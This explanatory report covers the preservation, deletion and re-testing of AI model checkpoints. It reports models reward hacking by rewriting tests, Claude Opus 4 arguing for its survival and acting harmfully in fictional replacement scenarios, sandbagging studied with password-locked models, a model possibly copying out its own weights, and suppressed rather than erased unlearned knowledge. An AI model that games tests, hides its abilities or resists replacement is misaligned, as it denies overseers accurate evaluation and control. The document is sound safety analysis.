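Pruning means deleting older checkpoints according to a rule. Defaults vary by tool. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing in NeMo AutoModel* describes a training tool that keeps every checkpoint unless the user sets a limit. With a limit of two, the tool keeps the two most recent checkpoints and the one with the best validation score, which measures performance on data held back from training. It also removes partial files left by interrupted saves.

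OpenPipe's software has a command that deletes every checkpoint except the latest and the one with the highest validation reward. Users can rank the checkpoints by another measure instead. According to OpenPipe's guide, deleted checkpoints generally cannot be recovered.

Storage companies recommend similar rules. MinIO's *A Practitioner's Guide* suggests keeping the last three to five routine saves for about a week, moving occasional milestone checkpoints to an archive, and automating both steps.

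These rules suit a healthy run, where an engineer needs the latest checkpoint to recover from a crash and the best one to release or develop further. When a run fails, the most informative checkpoint is often neither the latest nor the best.

Suppose a model solves coding tasks honestly until step 200, then learns to rewrite the tests, and its reward keeps rising until step 500. The latest checkpoint and the one with the highest reward both come from after the cheating began. A rule that keeps only the highest-reward checkpoints would delete the last honest one, and the team would lose the best place to roll back to and the evidence of how the cheating started.

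Ranking checkpoints by a fixed test that the model cannot exploit would help, because the best-scoring one would then probably come from before the cheating took over. The rule would still delete the checkpoints in between, which a researcher would need to tell whether the change was sudden or gradual. Similarly, when a run diverges, the software keeps a good checkpoint and a broken one but deletes the ones from the transition. LLM360 kept the intermediate checkpoints from its first K2 loss spike, and without them it could not have published how the spike developed.

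A weekly expiry rule can delete files before engineers notice a fault. Marin discovered some of the faults in its abandoned Bison stage only after tens of thousands of steps, and a behaviour problem may emerge only when testers or users try the finished model. The rule also keeps deleting files during an investigation unless someone suspends it.

NVIDIA's tool has two features that can protect evidence. It never prunes a checkpoint that a link in the main checkpoint folder points to, so an engineer can preserve an interesting checkpoint by adding a link. It also does not overwrite completed checkpoints. If a team rolls back and the new run reaches a step that the failed run had already saved, the save stops with an error. The engineers must then delete the old checkpoint or write the new run to a different folder. Using a different folder keeps the failed branch, but a hurried engineer could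 just as easily delete the old checkpoint.

A large lab could preserve a few more checkpoints cheaply. For a trillion-parameter model, archiving five full training states from around a failure would cost less than $1,000 a year, and archiving only the weights would cost about $135. Choosing which checkpoints to keep before the pruning rule runs is harder, so an alarm about a loss spike or suspicious reward should also stop the deletion of recent saves.

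### Disposable runs and public ones

Some researchers decide before a run starts that they will not keep its weights. In *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, Shapiro (2026) changed a small open model so that it could pass information through the same layers repeatedly. Exploratory runs that fully retrained those layers were labelled "disposable_measurement". Under the project's rules, no later model could be built from such a run, and once the measurements were complete, the researcher had to delete any checkpoint that did not qualify for further use.

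The rules treated successful checkpoints very differently. Each checkpoint Shapiro promoted for further work received a record with a SHA-256 hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Any change to the file produces a different code. The software had to identify the exact file and its test results before continuing from a checkpoint, and it would not continue from one that had lost too much of its earlier ability.

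The model had only about 500 million parameters, and a full training state would take up roughly 7 gigabytes, so disk space can hardly explain the deletions. The label prevents anyone from later mistaking an experiment for an approved model and building on it. A lab with thousands of experimental checkpoints needs that protection more than a single researcher does.

Once a model is deleted, the measurements are the only evidence left. Shapiro kept and reported negative results that helped locate the method's limits. For example, no attempt to teach the model to run its task in reverse succeeded without damaging either what it had already learned or its general ability. A researcher with a new question about a deleted model would have to train it again. That is affordable at 500 million parameters but could cost millions of dollars for a large model, and the second run might not fail in the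 same way.

Open projects publish checkpoints from during training. *SmolLM3 Checkpoints*, a Hugging Face page, offers 118 from pretraining, one for every 40,000 steps (94.4 billion tokens), in a single series from the first stage of training to the third. Outsiders can, without asking the company for access, use them to find roughly when an ability appeared.

SmolLM3's checkpoints are regularly spaced, but a sudden change that lasted 5,000 steps could still fall entirely between two of them. They also come from a run that worked, while LLM360's K2 release includes the checkpoints that went wrong. A few well-chosen checkpoints from a bad run may be more useful for studying failure than a hundred evenly spaced ones from a good run.

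These detailed rules come from open projects, a small research project, software makers and storage vendors. They don't show how long a frontier lab such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind keeps a failed checkpoint. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of models it has publicly released, but that promise doesn't cover abandoned training runs.

### Finding every copy

Deleting a model completely is harder than deleting files from one folder, because the lab first has to find every copy. Checkpoints are saved to several tiers of storage to protect a run from crashes, so copies may remain on the drives of individual machines, in shared storage, in a cloud account and in backups. Engineers may also have downloaded copies for testing.

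The same model can also exist in more than one format. During training, NVIDIA's tool saves a checkpoint in pieces, or shards, written by different chips. It can then combine the shards into a version that other software can load. If only the combined version is deleted, anyone with access to the shards could rebuild it.

Many customers set up cloud storage to protect against accidental deletion, which can leave copies that are easy to overlook. On Google Cloud, a customer can keep older versions of a file after replacing or deleting it. If the customer then deletes an old version, it can become "soft-deleted", which means it can still be restored for a limited time. Google charges for all of this data, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charges for every version a customer retains. An unexpected storage charge can therefore be a clue that a supposedly deleted model still exists.

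A lab that has recorded a checkpoint's hash can scan its storage for files with the same hash, even if someone has renamed them. But combining shards, compressing the file or changing the number format produces a different hash. To find those versions, the lab needs a record of who loaded the checkpoint and what they made from it.

That record also has to cover derivative models, meaning models built from the checkpoint's weights or trained on its outputs. Deleting the checkpoint doesn't affect them, so the lab must decide whether its reason for deletion applies to them too. The lab can leave them alone if it only wants to free disk space, but if it wants to remove a dangerous ability, a derivative may still have that ability.

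Even a well-resourced lab can miss something. When OpenAI locked away Internal Model 1 in July 2026, it found one checkpoint late.

### Destroying the keys and proving deletion

A lab can make deletion easier by encrypting each checkpoint before storing it. Destroying every copy of the encryption key then makes all the encrypted copies unreadable, including backups that would be slow or impractical to erase one by one. NIST SP 800-88, guidance on erasing storage media from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers this method.

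Key destruction works only if the lab planned for it by giving each checkpoint or project its own key. If hundreds of checkpoints share one key, destroying it would also destroy models the lab wants to keep. The lab must also find every backup of the key, just as it would otherwise have to find every backup of the model. Destroying the key has no effect on decrypted copies, such as weights loaded on a running machine or exported for an experiment.

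Deletion is even harder to prove. A lab can use a hash to show that a particular file existed and that it erased the right one, but not that no other copy exists. At best, it can offer strong evidence: a list of every known copy, logs of each deletion, a record that the encryption keys were destroyed, and a search for leftover copies by someone outside the team that did the work. This evidence depends on the list being complete, so a lab that logged every copy from the start of training can make a much more convincing case than one that reconstructs the list afterwards.

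The US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection and competition regulator, has ordered companies to destroy models. A forgotten copy may matter little when a lab is clearing out old files voluntarily, but it could put a company under such an order in breach. The company has to convince a regulator that does not run its storage systems that the model is gone. Some legal duties last until a model is deleted, so companies also need evidence of when they deleted it.

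A lab should finish its investigation before it deletes anything, because it can't test deleted weights. After deletion, it can keep the hashes and the record of why the run failed. Nobody can run the model from these, though a detailed record could help someone train a similar one.

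## Arguments for and against preserving a model judged unsafe

Storage is cheap enough for a large lab to keep a failed model for decades, so whether to delete one depends mostly on how useful and how dangerous it is. Anthropic has made the most detailed public promise to keep old models, but its wording excludes most failed checkpoints.

### What Anthropic promised

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models and of all models "deployed for significant internal use moving forward". It will keep them for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". It also promised that when it retires a model, it will interview the model about its development and use, and store the record with the weights.

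"Moving forward" most naturally limits the promise about internal models to those deployed after the announcement. Anthropic doesn't define "significant", and a checkpoint that researchers only tested was arguably never "deployed". The promise covers only weights, so Anthropic could discard the rest of the training state without breaking it. The table applies the wording to several kinds of checkpoint, including two from other parts of this history.

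| Checkpoint | Would the promise cover it? |
|---|---|
| A retired public model, such as Claude Opus 3 | Yes |
| A public update withdrawn within days, like OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o | Probably, because the public used it |
| A research model that many employees use every day | Probably, if the use began after the announcement |
| The early Claude Opus 4 snapshot that Apollo Research advised against releasing | Unclear, because Anthropic released a later version |
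| A finished model that fails its safety review before anyone puts it to work | No |
| A run that diverged or scored too low | No |

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds in September 2026. The company's head of safety systems said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. A preservation promise worded like Anthropic's would cover such a model only if employees were already making significant use of it.

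The promise could also end if Anthropic closes. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the policy but suggests that Anthropic arrange for someone else to take over the weights in that case.

### Anthropic's reasons, and the retirement of Claude Opus 3

Anthropic gives four reasons for the policy. Some Claude models have misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Some users value particular old models. Researchers can learn from past models, especially by comparing them with newer ones. Most speculatively, models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

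The second reason hardly applies to a model the public never used, but the other three can apply to it at least as strongly as to a released one. A model that schemed during testing may be more likely to resist deletion than a well-behaved product, and researchers may have more to learn from it. If models have interests, an unreleased model has them too. Anthropic's limits depend on how widely people used a model, which matters most for the second reason.

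Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use it, and developers can request access. The model's answers in its retirement interview expressed interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works", so Anthropic set up a newsletter for its weekly essays. Staff review the essays but don't edit them.

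These steps go well beyond storing a file, but Anthropic chose an unusually easy case. Opus 3 was popular, and when it came out in 2024, Anthropic considered it the company's most aligned model. Anthropic does not promise to do the same for every model. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* describes the retirement of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in mid-June 2026 as another test of the policy. Opus 4's behaviour when threatened with replacement was Anthropic's main example of why the policy was needed.

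### What OpenAI and Google have said

OpenAI's clearest statement about keeping an old model is a social media post by its chief executive, Sam Altman. When the company retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT at the end of April 2025, he wrote that it would keep the weights on "a special hard drive" to give to historians, according to TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4*. The post is about one successful model and isn't a general policy.

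In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asks the company to publish a clear policy on what happens to a model's weights after it is retired. In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of GPT-4o, or at least promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded by October, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report.

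Google DeepMind does not appear to have made a promise like Anthropic's. In *Proposal*, a post on Google's developer forum, an independent developer asks the company to put Gemini 2.5 into escrow, with a third party holding a copy, and later release the weights. The post is not evidence of Google's plans.

The campaigners argue that GPT-4o is safe to publish because OpenAI rated its cybersecurity, biological and autonomy risks as low. Publishing the weights would preserve a model reliably, since thousands of people could copy them. But nobody could delete all those copies, so publication is a poor option for a model the lab considers unsafe.

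### The case for keeping the weights

Deleting a model is permanent, so a lab that expects to learn more about it has a reason to wait. A better test might show that the model was less dangerous than it seemed, or researchers might need the old weights to investigate a later incident.

Some people who reject other reasons Anthropic gives still support the research argument. Simon Willison, a software developer whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls the ideas about model welfare "bizarre science fiction" but is fully in favour of archiving weights. Researchers could use the saved weights of a model that misbehaved to look for the internal causes, check whether a new monitoring method would have caught the misbehaviour, or test a proposed repair.

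Telling models that their weights will survive retirement may give them less reason to resist it. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 in fictional scenarios, the model argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially if its successor would not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but engaged in harmful behaviour when the scenario left it no other options. Mowshowitz adds that future models will learn how companies treated earlier ones and may cooperate more if that treatment was good.

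Anthropic's announcement doesn't report any test of whether promising to store a model makes it less likely to resist replacement. A lab could test this by running the same replacement scenarios with and without the promise. Until then, the evidence that models resist replacement is clearer than the evidence that storage helps.

Olle Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, rejects this argument. He thinks that if people have to adopt a policy to avoid provoking a dangerous AI, they should not have developed and deployed it. That is a good reason to be careful about what to build, but it is little help to a lab that discovers the problem after training.

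The final argument for preservation concerns the model's own interests. If a model can be harmed, keeping its weights might let people treat it better later and compensate it for past mistreatment. It could also help a lab bargain with a misaligned model. For example, the lab might offer to run the model again under safe conditions if it reveals what it was trying to do. The lab could keep that promise only if it still had the weights.

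### Whether storage benefits the model

The essay *Model weight preservation* supports Anthropic's policy as a precedent but doubts that storage by itself does much for a model's welfare. The author compares weights to DNA. If someone kept a dead person's DNA and later used it to create people who led happy lives, the dead person would not have survived, and the new people's happiness would not compensate for harm done to the original.

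Weights differ from DNA because they encode most of a model's psychology. One reply is that even an exact psychological and genetic double in a distant galaxy would not help someone survive death. On this view, survival requires the same individual to continue, and a similar one isn't enough.

It is also unclear which individual a lab would need to preserve. One candidate is the model as it runs on a particular piece of hardware. Preserving every such instance would mean keeping all the machines, which the author considers far too expensive. Another candidate is a single conversation, which may run on several machines in turn. Storing a copy of the weights would not continue either one.

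Storing a model's weights looks more useful if a being can survive through a copy that inherits its psychology. But the lab may have run many lines of copies, and one stored copy would continue only one of them. One proposal is to preserve the first hardware that held the weights, since all the later copies descend from it. This is cheap but depends on a disputed theory of survival.

These doubts also weaken the argument about resistance. A promise to store weights can reassure a model only if the model cares about its weights. The essay cites Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which records occasional sadness about conversations ending and "a sense that the conversational instance dies". Storing the weights would not address that concern. When the author asked instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, they said they would rather have their weights modified than preserved exactly.

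A model's answers about its retirement are weak evidence of what it wants, because they depend on who asks and how. Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave Anthropic "generally neutral" views about its retirement, while some users whom Mowshowitz quotes report seeing much more distress. He doubts that either setting reveals the model's "real" preferences.

The essay's objections do not affect the research argument. Bargaining could also still work to some extent, since a model might care about being run again even if philosophers doubt that it would be the same individual. But the objections make storage a poor substitute for treating a model well while it is in use.

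### The case for destroying the weights

Häggström accepts that Anthropic's reasons make a considerable case for preserving models, but argues that the case fails for a sufficiently dangerous one. He imagines a lab discovering after release that a model is extremely capable at making biological weapons, attacking computers or improving itself, and shutting it down. If the lab keeps the weights, an outsider could steal them, or the model or a related AI could copy them out. He concludes that in that situation Anthropic should break its promise to keep the weights, and that the situation is plausible enough that Anthropic shouldn't have made the promise.

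The scenario depends on pre-release tests missing the danger. Häggström considers this likely because a capable model may deliberately underperform (sandbagging) and because users have often discovered new abilities months after a release.

His argument also limits how much irreversibility counts in favour of keeping a model. Deletion is permanent, but so is theft, because a lab can't recall a stolen copy. The risk of theft builds up over time. If the chance of theft is p each year, the chance of at least one theft in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1 per cent a year, a model kept for 30 years would have a 26 per cent chance of being stolen.

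A stolen model may do less harm as it ages, once other models have the same abilities and people have built defences against them. Its research value probably falls too, so the risk and the benefit of keeping it are both greatest in the early years. Deleting the model stops a thief from getting a finished copy, but the lab would still know how to train a similar one.

*Model weight preservation* calls Häggström's concern "fairly compelling". An unconditional promise might make it easier to bargain with a misaligned AI, but according to the paper, it's doubtful that anyone would believe it. A promise with stated safety exceptions would be more credible. Anthropic's announcement contains none, so if the company had to delete a covered model in an emergency, it would break its promise, and future models might learn of it. Publishing an exception in advance would damage trust less.

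### Encrypted storage with divided keys

Labs can also keep a model in a form that no single person can use, by encrypting the weights, storing them offline and dividing the key among several people or organisations. A reader commenting on Häggström's essay proposed an isolated, maximum-security facility in which researchers could study a dangerous model for a limited time, perhaps with a fixed date for permanent deletion.

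In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a key into n shares so that any k of them recover it, while fewer reveal nothing. The lab chooses a random polynomial of degree k − 1 whose value at zero is the key, then gives each holder another point on it. If k = 3, the polynomial is a parabola, which any three shares determine, but two shares are compatible with every possible key.

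Suppose five people each hold a share of an encryption key, and any three shares are enough to recover it. If a thief has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting each share, the chance of getting at least three is about 0.12 per cent. The thief would also need the encrypted file. But if all five holders work in the same office and use the same computer system, one break-in could expose every share, and the 0.12 per cent estimate would be far too low.

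Dividing the decryption key among several holders answers much of the objection about theft, as long as the weights stay encrypted. The model also can't escape by itself, because it can't run while encrypted. Another AI with access to the lab's systems could still steal the encrypted file or deceive the holders, so they need to keep their shares of the key off those systems.

Researchers have to decrypt the weights to run the model, which creates a new opportunity for theft or escape. A lab can limit the danger with short sessions on isolated machines, but it can't allow unrestricted research while keeping the weights permanently encrypted. OpenAI put security first after the July 2026 incident by encrypting IM1 and restricting research access to it (OpenAI, 2026).

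Encryption lets the lab change course later if enough holders keep their shares of the key. In the five-person example, losing three shares would make the model unrecoverable. Dividing the key also doesn't stop anyone who controls the storage from erasing the encrypted file, so the lab would need to give copies to separate custodians. An outside custodian could also preserve the model if the company closed, but each extra copy is another that could be stolen.

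Encrypted storage might satisfy a model that objects only to erasure, if it believed the lab would keep its weights, but it would do nothing for a model that wants to stay in use or pursue its goals. On welfare grounds, storage preserves the chance to compensate the model later but isn't itself compensation. Someone would still have to decide that running the model was safe and worthwhile, so a promise to compensate it should include a date or condition for reviewing whether to run it.

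Häggström's objection still holds for the most dangerous models. If a theft could contribute to a catastrophe, even a 0.12 per cent chance of theft may be too high, and the lab should delete the weights once it has learned what it urgently needs to know. For less dangerous models, divided keys probably reduce the risk enough to justify keeping the weights for research. Either choice depends on knowing how dangerous the model is. If a lab locks away only the models it knows to be dangerous, a sandbagging model could remain in ordinary storage, labelled as having scored too low.

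## Testing a shelved checkpoint for hidden capabilities

A model may score badly because the test was weak. The same weights can do much better with a different prompt, more attempts, suitable tools or a little further training. Using these techniques is called elicitation, and the elicitation gap is the difference between how a model performed on a test and how it could perform with the best techniques. A shelved checkpoint's weights stay the same while the techniques improve, so its recorded score becomes a worse guide to its ability over time.

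### Why a score is a lower bound

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of tasks. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would lead it to give such answers, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability. Asking a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not.

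A success therefore proves more than a failure does. If a model fails, the tester knows only that one prompt and one set of tools did not work, and nobody can try every prompt. For this reason, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's capability evaluation as a lower bound and recommends publishing it with the test conditions.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 METR finding that, on certain agentic tasks, changing the elicitation method made much more difference than changing the model version. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have drawn latent capabilities out of models long after release.

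### Measuring the gain in training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures the gains from different techniques in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with a technique, and a model without it would need compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means the technique helped as much as five times the training compute would have.

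| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
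| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on one mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text, then taking a majority vote | Over 6 on two science benchmarks, over 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks | About 10% | Over 16 or 64 times |

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. They worked from other people's published results and don't place much confidence in any single figure. The gains also tend to be limited to one kind of task, and it was unclear how far they would add up.

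A lab can't simply multiply a modern checkpoint's score by these figures. Post-training now teaches many models to reason step by step and use tools, so part of the gain is already in the weights. Some improvements are also worth more in larger runs, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which extends the measure to training algorithms, lets the gain vary with compute.

### Better prompts

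Prompting takes almost no compute and can still greatly change a result. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed only the first two tokens of each answer from Olmo-3-7B, the pretrained version of the Allen Institute's smaller model. The first token was a full stop and a blank line, and the second was "Okay". Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 42 to 78 per cent. A version of the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 75 per cent.

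If a lab had shelved the base model because of its first score, it would have recorded little more than half of what the model could do. The opening contains no mathematics and no instruction to reason, so the ability must already have been in the weights.

The researchers found the opening without using an answer key. They listed the 20 openings the model was most likely to produce, used each one to sample 16 answers to each of 30 problems, and chose the opening whose answers agreed with each other most. Its accuracy was within 1.1 percentage points of the best of 500 openings. The search takes about 9,600 answers, but a lab has to repeat it for each model. For Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, the best opening was "Alright" followed by a comma, which raised accuracy from 72 to 87 per cent.

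Starting an answer with "Okay" works as a cue because the word opens 83 per cent of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo 3's midtraining data. When Wang and colleagues replaced the word with "chicken" throughout the data and trained the model again, starting an answer with "Chicken" raised accuracy from 2.4 to 37.2 per cent. Anyone who still has an old checkpoint's training data can therefore search it for cues.

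The effect is weaker on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition. Forcing the model to begin its answers with "Alright" raised its accuracy from 10.0 to 13.2 per cent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 19.3 per cent.

A prompt can also show whether later training removed an ability or only suppressed it. GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4.1 at listening to a troubled user without giving advice. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) retested both models on 30 scenarios with one added instruction to reflect, validate, and advise only if asked. GPT-5 then held back its advice, which showed that it still had the ability. Holding back advice is more a matter of manner than skill, but the same test would work on two checkpoints from one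 branch.

### Repeated attempts

If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds on 2 per cent of independent tries has about a 98 per cent chance (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 200. For someone who needs one working software exploit, this model is almost as useful as a reliable one if a program can check each attempt. Without an automatic check, that person would have to search through 200 attempts, of which only about four would work.

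The formula applies to a single problem and assumes that the tries are independent. It can be badly misleading when p is an average over a whole benchmark. A model that always solves 2 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest also averages 2 per cent, but extra tries won't help it. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 10 per cent on the AIME problems, and Zhang and colleagues found that it solved 30 per cent of them when given 16 tries at each. It would have solved 81 per cent if every problem had been equally hard for it. A lab should therefore keep the success rate for each problem as well as the average.

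The same arithmetic limits what a lab can conclude when a model fails every try. After n failures in a row, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 3/n. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of 1.2 per cent. At that rate, at least one of 1,000 tries would almost certainly succeed.

More sophisticated sampling can beat plain repetition. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly resamples an answer to favour text to which the model assigns high probability. Without training, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on several benchmarks and sometimes beat it. Zhang and colleagues later found that it added 2.4 to 3.5 points on MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME under a cap of 8,192 tokens per answer. On AIME, the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4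 per cent.

A different search may succeed where that one fails. In *Sampling via Decision-Flow*, Mi and Huang (2026) built a tree of partial solutions, scored the finished ones and used the scores to guide the earlier choices. Their method scored 45.6 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 38.9 per cent for Karan and Du's approach and 39.9 per cent for a model trained by reinforcement learning.

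### Tools and agent software

A model that acts as an agent runs inside a harness, the software that passes it information, carries out its commands and controls when it tries again. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6 to 53.6 per cent on software-engineering tasks, depending on the harness. Replacing that model with Claude Opus 4 within a single harness raised the score by 24 points, only slightly more than the 20-point spread between harnesses.

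Newer models seem to depend less on the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8 per cent with a harness of about 100 lines of code and 77.6 per cent with a much more elaborate one. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites a benchmark in which weaker models were more sensitive to their harness. An old checkpoint may therefore gain more from a new harness than a current model does, in which case results from current models would understate the old checkpoint's gain.

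A modern harness can also make an old model look worse. *Finding the Right Fit* cites evidence that agents trained with a minimal harness do much worse when their tools change. A retest should include the tools and message formats used in the checkpoint's training, as well as the best current ones.

### A little fine-tuning

Very small changes to the weights can bring out abilities that prompts miss. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* trained 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters and recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95 per cent of the gap.

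Model size also affects how well elicitation works. According to *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 were enough to bring out substantial reasoning ability in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The 7-billion and 1.5-billion versions improved only slightly or got worse. A lab therefore learns little about a large checkpoint when a method fails on a smaller model from the same family.

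In these experiments, nobody knew beforehand for certain what the model could do. Greenblatt and colleagues solved that problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained capable 7-billion-parameter models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers used the password to measure how much ability was hidden, then tried to recover that ability without it.

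For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, required a few hundred examples. Demonstrations on one subject often unlocked ability in others. But demonstrations from a weaker model left much of the ability hidden however many the researchers used, which is a problem for any lab testing a model that outperforms the lab's own experts.

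Real hidden abilities may be harder to bring out. The locked models had learned a simple rule, and the training that hid the skill also taught them to perform well whenever the password appeared. That may have made the skill easier to unlock. In a small experiment with models that had learned to hide an ability from the start of training, unlocking it took two to four times as much data.

### Tests for deliberate underperformance

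Hidden capabilities are harder to find when a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, studied this problem with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless given a password, and a blue team had to find those two.

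The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and looking for signs of deception in their internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three harmless models as sandbaggers, partly because the red team had given some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. In a second phase, with another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the blue team classified two of the five correctly.

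Training on one correct demonstration of a test fully restored both sandbaggers' performance. The blue team still failed to win because some harmless models improved too. One gained 10 points on the science questions, and the team continued to suspect it. The team also ran out of time to train on the hacking task where one sandbagger was underperforming.

Light training is better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. A lab deciding how securely to store a checkpoint mainly needs the higher score that the model gets after training, and can find out later whether the model was hiding something. The lab needs a demonstration for each dangerous task, because a model that sandbagged selectively kept doing so after it was trained on other tasks or trained to stop refusing requests.

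Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals. Their study also used only ten models, five of them from a practice game, and one blue team, which is too few to estimate a detection rate.

### Knowledge that a lab tried to remove

A lab might try to remove dangerous knowledge from a checkpoint through further training, called unlearning, instead of locking the checkpoint away. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that existing methods tend to hide knowledge more than they erase it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes one way this happens, in which the training causes some neurons to suppress the knowledge without removing it.

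Later training can accidentally restore material that was removed from a model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on harmless data that didn't overlap with the removed material, and the models still tended to recover some of it. The ideal comparison is a model retrained from scratch without the material, which should not recover it from unrelated data.

*Representational Inertia* (2026) looks for the knowledge without retraining. The method runs the unlearned model but replaces its internal activity at a chosen layer with that of the original model. With an unlearning method called RMU, accuracy on the forbidden subject jumped back to its original level when the swap was made at layer 6, even though two RMU-edited layers came after it. With another method, ELM, recovery was gradual and required a swap past nearly all of the edited layers.

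That result doesn't prove the unlearned model kept the knowledge, because the original model's activity might have supplied it. To check, the researchers computed a correction from the unlearned model alone. This correction recovered part of the lost accuracy, so the model had kept at least some of the knowledge. Until a checkpoint has passed relearning tests, a lab should store it as securely as the version from before unlearning.

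### Does reinforcement learning reveal abilities or create them?

Reinforcement learning takes more compute than the methods above and can change a model much more. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether it adds reasoning ability at all. They compared Qwen and Llama models before and after training on mathematics, code and visual problems, and counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct.

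The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. At 128 attempts on the mathematics benchmark Minerva, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version. The researchers concluded that training made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but caused it to lose others. Lucky guesses can't explain much of this, because when the team read the original model's reasoning on 25 rarely solved school problems that it had answered correctly, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

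A lab with a tree of checkpoints should test the parent as well as the final model, because a base checkpoint given many attempts may solve problems that its reinforcement-trained descendant can no longer solve.

To narrow down what the training contributes, Zhang and colleagues let the base model write each answer and substituted the trained model's choice only where the two models preferred different next tokens, about 4 per cent of the time. This recovered 90.5 per cent of the trained model's gain on the AIME problems. Using the base model's own first choice in those places improved results much less. The base model could carry out most of each solution but often failed to choose the right direction, and someone with only the base model would not know which choices to correct.

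*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues against judging the training by results over hundreds of attempts. If a model succeeds once in eight tries, a simple estimate of its chance of success over 256 tries is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is practically 1. Further training on that problem can't improve the measure, but it can make the model's answers less varied and worsen its results on other problems. The researchers also found problems that a model had failed 256 times and later learned to solve. When they trained only on problems the model had not yet solved, its results over 256 tries rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. However, a model with a 1 per cent success rate can still fail 256 times in a row, so it may have had some of these abilities from the start.

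Experiments on tasks that the original model consistently fails give stronger evidence of new ability. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a vision-language model solved no mazes with two or more turns in up to 512 attempts. After training, it solved about 10 per cent of those with two turns. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used programming problems that the original model never solved. The researchers first rewarded the model for each test its code passed, then only for passing all of them. After a long period of failure, the model found the key strategy and its success rate rose to nearly 100 per cent.

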